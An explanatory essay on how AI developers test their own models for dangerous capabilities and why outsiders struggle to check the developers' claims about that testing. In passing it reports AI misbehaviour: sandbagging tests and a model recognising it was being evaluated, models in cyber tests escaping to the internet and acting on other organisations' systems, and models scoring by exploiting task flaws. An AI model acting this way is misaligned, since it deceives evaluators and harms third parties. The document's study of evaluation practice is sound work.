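# How AI developers ran their own safety evaluations: judging claims that outsiders cannot check

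## What model access can and cannot show about past testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects as cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that could put a system beyond human control. In a common cyber test, the capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide secret text on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In a biology test, testers may ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its score with those of human experts.

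Developers run many of these tests themselves before they release a model. They also hire outside firms such as Irregular, which supplies environments for cyber tests, and give access to non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, following a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets thresholds of ability and the safeguards each one requires. One such framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with preliminary tests. If these "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities", the developer runs deeper tests to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to then argue for release. The developer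 can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards make it safe. Anthropic used both arguments in 2025. It said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below the threshold and so did not need the strong safeguards.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, doubts that test results change companies' decisions much in practice. Even so, a company that justifies releasing a model by saying it "cannot do X" is relying on a low score. Low scores are hard to interpret because a model may fail either because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't find a way to get it to, whereas a success shows fairly directly that it can.

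### Claims about the model, claims about the testing

Developers make claims about the model, such as "The model fails this task," and process claims about how they carried out an evaluation, such as "We tried hard, on the final version, a hundred times, and we are reporting everything." Both usually appear in the system card, which some developers call a model card, the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests at release. Anthropic published one system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together. A developer that has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also files a confidential Model Report with the EU AI Office. A test that gets one line in the system card could take up several pages in the Model Report.

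Of the four kinds of process claim, claims about effort attract the most argument. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Much of that work goes into the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the important ones in view. Leaving that feature out would be under-elicitation, which means doing too little of this work, so that the score understates the model's ability. Budget matters as much. In a cyber test by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write)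 improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still climbing at the largest budget.

Developers also make claims about which version of a model they tested and which prompts they used. A developer saves many checkpoints, which are versions of the model at single points in its training, and may test a different one from the one it releases. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* points out that Anthropic ran some of the model's bioweapons evaluations on different checkpoints from the released one. Testers may also use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It gives whatever answer it has to a question about a dangerous pathogen, while the public version would decline. The prompts matter too, because what testers tell a model about its situation can change what it does.

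Then there is the number of samples. A sample is one attempt by the model at one test item, so ten tries at one hacking challenge make ten samples. Developers may report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@10 of about 40 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the larger one better reflects the danger from an attacker who can retry.

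The last kind of claim is about results left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A company can leave out a finding without reporting a false number. Tests for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test, provide an example. A model might give wrong answers because it has learned that a high score would block its release. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, set up that situation for GPT-5.5, and the model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found clear signs of awareness that this was a test in 52 per cent of the samples, against none in the comparison runs. OpenAI's playbook reports both findings. If it had reported only the correct answers, it would still have been accurate,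 but much more reassuring.

Developers have published little of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the published reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation.

### Why an outsider can refute but not confirm

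Suppose an outsider gets access to the finished model, usually through an API (the interface by which other people's software sends it queries), and repeats the developer's test. Let C be the best score the model could reach on that test under a fixed scoring rule and budget. The developer's score D and the outsider's score O are both floors under C. Leaving luck and cheating aside, neither can exceed it:

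D ≤ C and O ≤ C.

If an outsider's score is higher than the developer's, the developer's test understated what the model could do. If the scores are equal, the outsider has learned that the model can do at least that well, which the developer's score already implied. The model's true capability could still be higher, because both teams may have used the same public harness, stopped at the same budget and missed the same ability.

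Replication still provides some evidence, because a matching score makes it unlikely that the developer invented the number. If the outsider also spent ten times the developer's stated budget without raising the score, the model's best achievable score is probably not much higher. But that confidence comes from the outsider's work. It doesn't show whether the developer spent a month or an afternoon on its own test, and a third party now has to trust two accounts of how testing was done. This problem may have no complete solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists proof of sufficient elicitation, strong enough to withstand sandbagging, among the things verifiers would want, but notes that it "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

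A reader can conclude even less from a lower score obtained by outside testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the public version of a model can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits can keep testers from collecting enough samples. Evaluators who get access before release are often short of time. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

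Queries reveal even less about sample counts and omissions. Suppose a developer reports no successes in 100 attempts, and an outsider with the same model and set-up finds that it succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The chance of 100 straight failures at that rate is 0.95^100, about 0.6 per cent, so something in the developer's account is very likely wrong. The testers may have run only ten attempts, used a weaker checkpoint, or left successes out of the count, but the outsider cannot tell which from the result. If the outsider also found no successes, the developer could still have run three attempts and reported 100.

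### When the refutation fails too

The best-known case of an outsider scoring higher than a developer shows how much the comparison depends on whether both ran the same test. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the model nicknamed Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's but did not explain why. Stein-Perlman assumes that the reason is weaker elicitation at Anthropic, but allows that there may be a good reason for it. Weaker elicitation is the most likely explanation for so large a gap, but outsiders cannot confirm it without Anthropic's records.

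If an outsider tests the released model and the developer tested an earlier checkpoint, their scores can differ and both be right, so the outsider's result may not refute the developer's. In that case the developer's mistake, if it made one, was assuming that the checkpoint represented the released model well enough, rather than putting too little effort into the test.

If a model from last spring failed a test then but passes it now with a harness that nobody had built at the time, it had the ability all along. The claim "this model cannot do X" was therefore false, and a release that relied on it relied on an error. The claim about the testing process may still be true, since the developer could have used every method then known. OpenAI draws a sensible distinction between "avoidable under-elicitation", which it calls "a measurement failure", and the case of a tester who has gone as far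 as is feasible and still sees the score rising, who should call the result a lower bound. An outsider who gets a higher score has shown that the developer's figure was too low, but showing that the shortfall was avoidable takes evidence about what the developer had available at the time.

Different scoring rules can produce different results even when testers put in the same effort. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set level of reliability) at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An outsider who counted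 those successes would get the higher figure, which would seem to show that METR had failed to draw out the model's full ability.

So refuting a developer's claim also requires information about how the test was run. The outsider has to match the model version, harness, budget and scoring rule, or at least know how they differ, and system cards often leave out the necessary details. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says of academic papers that a capability claim without its elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The same is true of claims made by developers and their critics.

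### The test environments of summer 2026

Within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed incidents in their own testing that nobody could have discovered by querying their models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had reached the internet from an environment designed to keep them off it. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In early August, Meta attributed a similar event to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In each case the models gained access to other organisations' systems, and a lawsuit in California followed.

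Anthropic's account is the most useful one here because the error was in a simple claim about how the tests were run. According to the test prompt, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the environment, and neither company knew. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs. Six were affected, the earliest in April, so Anthropic had been wrong about the conditions of its own tests for about three months.

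No amount of access to the models would have corrected the error. Someone who queries a model through an API supplies the prompt and the surroundings, and learns how the model behaves under those conditions. The model's answers do not reveal the network settings used in a test in April. A copy without safeguards could show what the model does when connected to the internet, but not whether it was connected during that test.

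In a fourth case from the same weeks, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unsanctioned actions online during its cyber tests. Here, however, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice. To outsiders, a model acting on the live internet during a test looks much the same whether or not the testers meant to connect it, and only the testers' records show what they intended.

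Such a record is an evaluation log, an automatically generated account of a test run that includes the model version, settings, inputs, outputs and scores. The transcripts that Anthropic searched in July are an example. An audit trail links these records so that others can reconstruct who ran which tests and when. A reader could start from a published score and trace it back to the runs behind it, the checkpoint and the person who launched them. Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

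Outside testers seldom see any of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have tested checkpoints through an API. Embedded assessments, which give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, are still a novelty. METR had such access at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. Outsiders may instead get an attestation, which is a statement signed by a person or by hardware that a specified process took place. OpenAI has given METR a similar assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Putting the company's name behind a statement makes a deliberate lie riskier, but an honest signer can still be mistaken, as an Anthropic employee could have been in June 2026 if asked to attest that the company's sealed cyber tests had no connection to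 the internet.

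## Reading a system card for what it says about test conduct

A reader without access to a developer's logs has to start with the system card. For each dangerous-capability test, the reader copies out what the developer says about effort, model version, number of attempts and omitted results, and marks each item as specified, vague or absent. A statement is specified if it is definite enough that a log could prove it false, and vague if it would be true of almost any test.

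The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, contains examples of all three. Anthropic's report of pass@30 for its cyber challenges is specified. Its statement that its models had "various tools and agentic harnesses" for automated biology tests is vague, because a web search and a few lines of looping code would make it true. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts, so a reader would mark both details as absent.

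A reader has to mark each test separately, because a developer can describe its hacking tests precisely and its biology tests vaguely in the same system card. A general statement at the start of a chapter counts for a particular test only if the developer says it applies to that test.

A specific statement can still be false, as the line about internet access in Anthropic's test prompts was, but Anthropic could at least check that line against its transcripts. When a system card omits a detail, the reader should treat it as unknown rather than assume that the developer did what its competitors usually do. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* applies the same rule to its database of test results, where a blank field means that nobody made a claim.

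### What the STREAM standard requires

Readers can easily miss what a system card leaves out unless they have a list of what it should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published such a list, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its 28 criteria cover six subjects: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model scored, how people or another baseline scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28.

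A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and a full point for meeting its fuller level. Six of the criteria deal most directly with how the developer ran the test.

| Subject | Minimum level | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which had safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's |
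| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard the testers tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try |
| Elicitation | A brief account of prompts, sampling method, tools, harness and any fine-tuning | The same in detail, with the fine-tuning data, the way testers designed the prompts, limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings |
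| Scores | A suitable statistic, such as the mean or the maximum | A clearly labelled figure and a reason for choosing that statistic |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs behind the statistics |
| Other conditions | Results under major variations, such as different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for those variations, or a reason for not testing any |

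Anyone checking process claims should apply a stricter standard than STREAM does when it awards half-points. A report can get half a point for uncertainty without giving the number of runs, and half a point for elicitation without giving a token limit, though these are two of the numbers a reader most needs.

STREAM is weakest on omissions. It requires developers to report the number of runs behind their statistics, so a developer that made twenty runs and averaged the ten lowest could write "ten runs" and get full credit. The criterion on other conditions comes closest to closing this gap, and McCaslin and colleagues defend it partly as a guard against cherry-picking. But a change of sampling strategy usually doesn't count as a new condition, and a developer's statement that it tested no other conditions is another process claim that outsiders cannot check.

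A few criteria elsewhere in the standard also concern test conduct. Developers should say whether they set their danger thresholds before or after running the test, how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented model, Apex 2.7. Its developer gives time stamps for the versions tested and reports a mean score of 47.3 per cent and a best score of 68.8 per cent over ten full runs of the benchmark. It also reports that six full-time researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation. An auditor could compare each of these statements with a log or a timesheet, but would have almost nothing to look for if the developer mentioned only "custom fine-tuning".

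Under STREAM, information counts only if it appears in the report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. This rule is sensible for grading a report but too narrow for judging a claim. A developer that gives its run count in a blog post has still made a definite statement, so the reader should mark the count as specified and note where it came from.

The standard doesn't cover red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, or trials that measure how much a model helps human participants. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyber tests would be fairly simple. They also warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full detail and score well.

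### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, applies the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who wrote the paper, had all helped write STREAM. The companies had released their reports between April and June, before the standard existed. Reed and his co-authors chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

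For most benchmarks, two of the three authors separately compared the report with each applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. For the Gemini report, only one did so at first. All three then met to settle disagreements, mostly by consensus and occasionally by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for objections.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on individual benchmarks met a smaller share. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. For their best-documented benchmarks, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

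On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Google DeepMind's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

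The virology test also shows that a reader can misread a result even when the developer states how it ran the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used but did not mention that it might be too easy to separate the two models.

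Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. These included full details of elicitation, an example question with a sample answer, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without a sample question, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

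A developer that hasn't committed in advance to which results would change its conclusion can reinterpret a high score after seeing it. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had indicative thresholds for internal use, but readers of the reports could not learn which combination of results would have produced a higher risk rating.

Reed and his co-authors suggest that developers may have kept quiet about elicitation because the details could help attackers or had commercial value. The companies may also not have thought to include them. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was harsher about that year's reports. He thought the companies were underestimating their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

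### How the system cards of 2026 compare

The comparison covers three reports, one area of risk and a few months of 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated it for 2026 system cards, so any judgement about progress must rely on looser evidence.

Some individual statements have become more precise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran the final rounds of its safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a check for sandbagging and refusals in its dangerous-capability tests. It drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots, according to the passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. This specifies the number of transcripts, how Anthropic chose them and which versions they came from, but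 a reader would still want to know how many came from the final model.

More companies now publish some information about their risk assessments. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), reviewers noted that xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had begun to share more about theirs, but judged that disclosures still fell short across the industry.

The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded nine companies, and elicitation was one of six indicators for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for autonomous research and scheming, and found "gaping holes" in xAI's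 evaluations, which included no data on AI research ability.

These grades are a poor substitute for a count of specified statements because they combine the quality of a company's tests with the quality of its reporting, and also cover outside testing and rewards for finding security flaws. The reviewers worked from public documents and the companies' own survey answers, so their praise for Anthropic's elicitation depends on what Anthropic said about it. A reader can conclude only that some statements in the best cards are now more precise than those in the cards of spring 2025, and that the most open developers still disclose far more than the least open.

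### Larger samples of public results

Studies with much larger samples have also found gaps in reporting, though little of their data comes from system cards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each entry included the minimum needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this meant the limit on output length and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are). For tests in which the model acts over many steps, they also looked for a description of the harness, the test plan and its limits.

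At least one of these items was missing for 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. None of the entries for multi-step tests had the plan or the limits. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of the basic items and the developers' contained 0.0 per cent.

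The 96.5 per cent figure describes this collection, and the share of system-card results that lack these details may differ. The collection draws heavily on leaderboards and community contributions, and it over-represents English-language benchmarks and large models. A blank may also mean that the information never made it into the database. The study leaves out decisions about the process, such as pilot runs and advance commitments, so it can't show how hard a developer tried or which runs the developer dropped. The comparison between developers and outsiders is the most relevant result, but it covers only 180 cases, which aren't specifically tests for dangerous capabilities.

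The study shows that readers can seldom compare two accounts of the same test. It found that 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the elicitation, the scoring or an error.

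The project's website has since grown to 134,652 results, and the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78 per cent have at least one undisclosed item. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 96.5 per cent because the project has changed its list of required items.

Two analyses presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covered claims instead of settings. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale and found 38.1 per cent well supported. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported, 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated and the rest in between. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. The sample therefore largely excludes the long system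 cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on their own sites.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* used a much smaller sample that was closer to those documents, with 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 developers. Readers could directly verify only 21 per cent of the claims (about 13) from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what a checker would need. The first two match the marks "vague" and "absent", and a developer could fix both by writing more carefully. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and with so few claims the percentage could easily have been several points higher or lower.

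### OpenAI's list for outside evaluators

A developer has itself published one of the more demanding lists. In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI recommends that reports on evaluations of advanced systems include:

- the claim at stake, which may be a comparison between systems, an estimate of the most a system can do, or a test of safeguards
- enough about the tasks to show which skills or failures they test
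- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where that applies
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the tested set-up matches the broader claim
- the checks for anything that could distort the result, such as shortcuts, refusals, sandbagging or test answers in the training data, and how confirmed cases affected the score

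This goes further on budgets and distorting effects than STREAM, whose checklist has no item on models that score by exploiting flaws in a task. It is weaker than STREAM on versions and statistics, since it has no items on whether the tested model was the one released or on confidence intervals. It also has no item on runs left out.

OpenAI addressed the list to third-party evaluators and made it "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Its promises about its own reports are looser. In a passage quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each risk category it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. It does not mention token budgets, retries or checks for distorted results. Anthropic promises to publish "key information" but leave out sensitive details.

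Developers meet parts of the list, but there is little sign that any developer meets all of it for every test. Anthropic searched the Opus 4.6 transcripts for sandbagging, which is the kind of check the last item describes, and OpenAI gave the number of attempts for some of its cyber tests in 2025. But the o3 report lacked full elicitation details, and the developers' entries in the Evaluation Cards study included none of the basic settings.

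OpenAI's reasons for wanting this information apply at least as strongly when a company tests its own product. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out principles for all evaluators, explicitly including model developers. It also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, and a developer clearly has one when it tests a model it hopes to sell.

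### What developers have reason to withhold

Some of the missing detail would be dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that the public get the research question, a general account of the methods, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, should also get full threat models and detailed methods and analysis. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets should stay with the developer and the few others who need them to act, such as national security agencies.

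The main reason for withholding test details is biological hazard. A question set about making a pathogen more transmissible could teach someone how to do it, and a prompt that got a model to answer could also work for an attacker. The forum also worries about drawing malicious people's attention to a promising method. The second reason is test leakage. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability. ISED concludes that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test set to prevent this. The third reason is trade secrets, since a harness that draws more out of a model in a test may also make a better product.

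These reasons justify only some of what developers leave out. Prompts and fine-tuning data could help an attacker, but knowing that testers made ten runs or used a checkpoint from three weeks before release would not. Even for a hazardous benchmark, the forum recommends publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed, yet none of the three reports from spring 2025 included one.

The forum places the details of elicitation in the middle tier, but records that many experts wanted them public and that it could not reach a consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent and general principles, such as the use of tools, while sharing the exact methods only with trusted parties. Someone with access to the records could check the number of hours, which they couldn't do with a claim like "we tried hard", though the number alone wouldn't show whether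 the work was any good.

The forum also reports an argument that developers should be more open about their testing when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, describing how testers failed to find the ability gives an attacker little help. Outsiders also need the description most in this case, because a low score may only reflect weak testing. The argument is limited because a method that fails on today's model might work on the next one, but it still makes secrecy harder to justify when a developer relies on a low score to release a model.

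If publishing the details would be dangerous, the developer can show them to a trusted third party. STREAM does not penalise a developer for leaving out sensitive information if the report states that an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, received that specific information, and if that body provides an attestation about it. Reed and colleagues propose this for elicitation, with the third party examining the full methods and stating publicly whether they followed best practice. A confidential filing, such as the Model Report to the EU AI Office, does not by itself give the public an attestation.

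A reader can't tell from a sentence such as "we shared our results with a government institute" what the institute received or checked. It may have received only a summary, or may have had no time to read the methods. A reader should mark such a sentence as vague unless the institute itself states both. Even then, an institute that has read only a description of the prompts can judge whether they were good, but it needs the logs to know whether the developer used them.

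## Checking which checkpoint was tested

A test score applies to one combination of checkpoint, system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and settings, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Readers can't identify any of these from the model's public name. Developers keep one name through weeks of further training, and sometimes release one checkpoint under two names.

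Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers set during training, and differ only in their safeguards. Yet R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3 for Fable and 88.0 for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The likely cause is Fable's safety classifier, a separate program that detects dangerous requests. When it flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 takes over partway through the task, so Fable's score may partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

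A new system prompt can also make an old result obsolete. Before releasing the two models, Anthropic found that they had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site. An API customer who writes a different prompt doesn't get that fix.

The reasoning budget can matter more than either. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within the organisers' $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, according to François Chollet of the ARC Prize (quoted in Willison, 2024).

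Updating a test's software can reorder models even when testers expect the update to be neutral. Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5's score then fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it doesn't consider these differences meaningful. That seems fair for gaps this small, but someone comparing an old system card with a new one could mistake the effect of the software update for a change in the model.

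Further training after a test does the most to make the results unreliable as evidence about the released model, because it changes the weights. Training a model to answer faster, refuse more often or write in a friendlier way can change its score on a test of something else.

### Questions to put to a system card

A reader can first check whether the developer names the version it tested. A product name is too vague. A snapshot label, a date or a phrase such as "the production release candidate" is better because someone with the logs could match it to a saved file.

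The next question is whether the tested checkpoint was the final version. If it wasn't, the reader needs to know how much training followed and what kind. The number of days is a poor guide to how much the scores changed, since a week spent training a model to refuse requests may change them more than a month of small fixes.

Results from outside testers need the same check. METR (2026) published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, but the observations date from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR discloses this date, so readers know to ask what Anthropic did to the model in between. It also notes that another of its reports calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early". When a report compares two models, both checkpoints need checking. In June, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally did better on 38 hard software tasks than "an early checkpoint"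 of Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that gain may have come from training that Mythos Preview also received before its release.

If the developer tested several checkpoints, whether the model looks safe can depend on whether the developer reports the highest, last or average score. Suppose three successive checkpoints score 40, 50 and 60 on a test where the developer treats scores of 55 or more as dangerous. The average of 50 looks safe, although the newest checkpoint is above the threshold. If the scores were instead 40, 60 and 50, the last score would look safe too, and only the highest would be above the threshold.

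A developer claiming that a model lacks an ability should report the highest score from any checkpoint it tested, because a lower score at a later checkpoint may only mean that the model has learned to refuse. The highest score tends to be slightly too high by chance. If five checkpoints are equally able and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five will on average be about 3.5 points above their true level. This error makes a danger test more cautious, but it exaggerates the model's ability in an advertisement. The released model may also be a checkpoint that the developer never tested, in which case the highest score does not cover it.

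The last thing to check is what the developer reran after its final change to the model or the test. Anthropic reported this clearly for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had solved some problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. For the single-agent version, it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration and marked three more answers wrong without rerunning anything, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. For the multi-agent version, it reran 11 affected problems with the leaks removed, and eight answers were still correct. The corrections are tiny, but a reader can tell which score came from a rerun and which from arithmetic.

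### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that the model had solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems on which other models scored about 2 per cent. This result came from internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, according to the dates in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, the research institute Epoch AI published its own test, in which o3 scored about 10 per cent.

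*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had "tuned for speed" the model it released. BusinessGhana adds that the December figure probably came from a version with more computing power, and that OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score. So the company had changed both the model and its computing budget. Epoch's harness and choice of problems may also have differed from OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company can work out how much each difference contributed to the gap between the scores.

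Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI sponsored the benchmark and that Epoch should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who contributed. If the sponsorship influenced Epoch at all, it is unlikely to have encouraged Epoch to publish a figure that embarrassed OpenAI.

Meta's case, also from April 2025, involved LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In its Llama 4 announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta promoted its Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". An Elo rating is calculated from wins and losses. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

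LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the Llama 4 answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules. When it tested the downloadable version, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. One user posted that it ranked 32nd.

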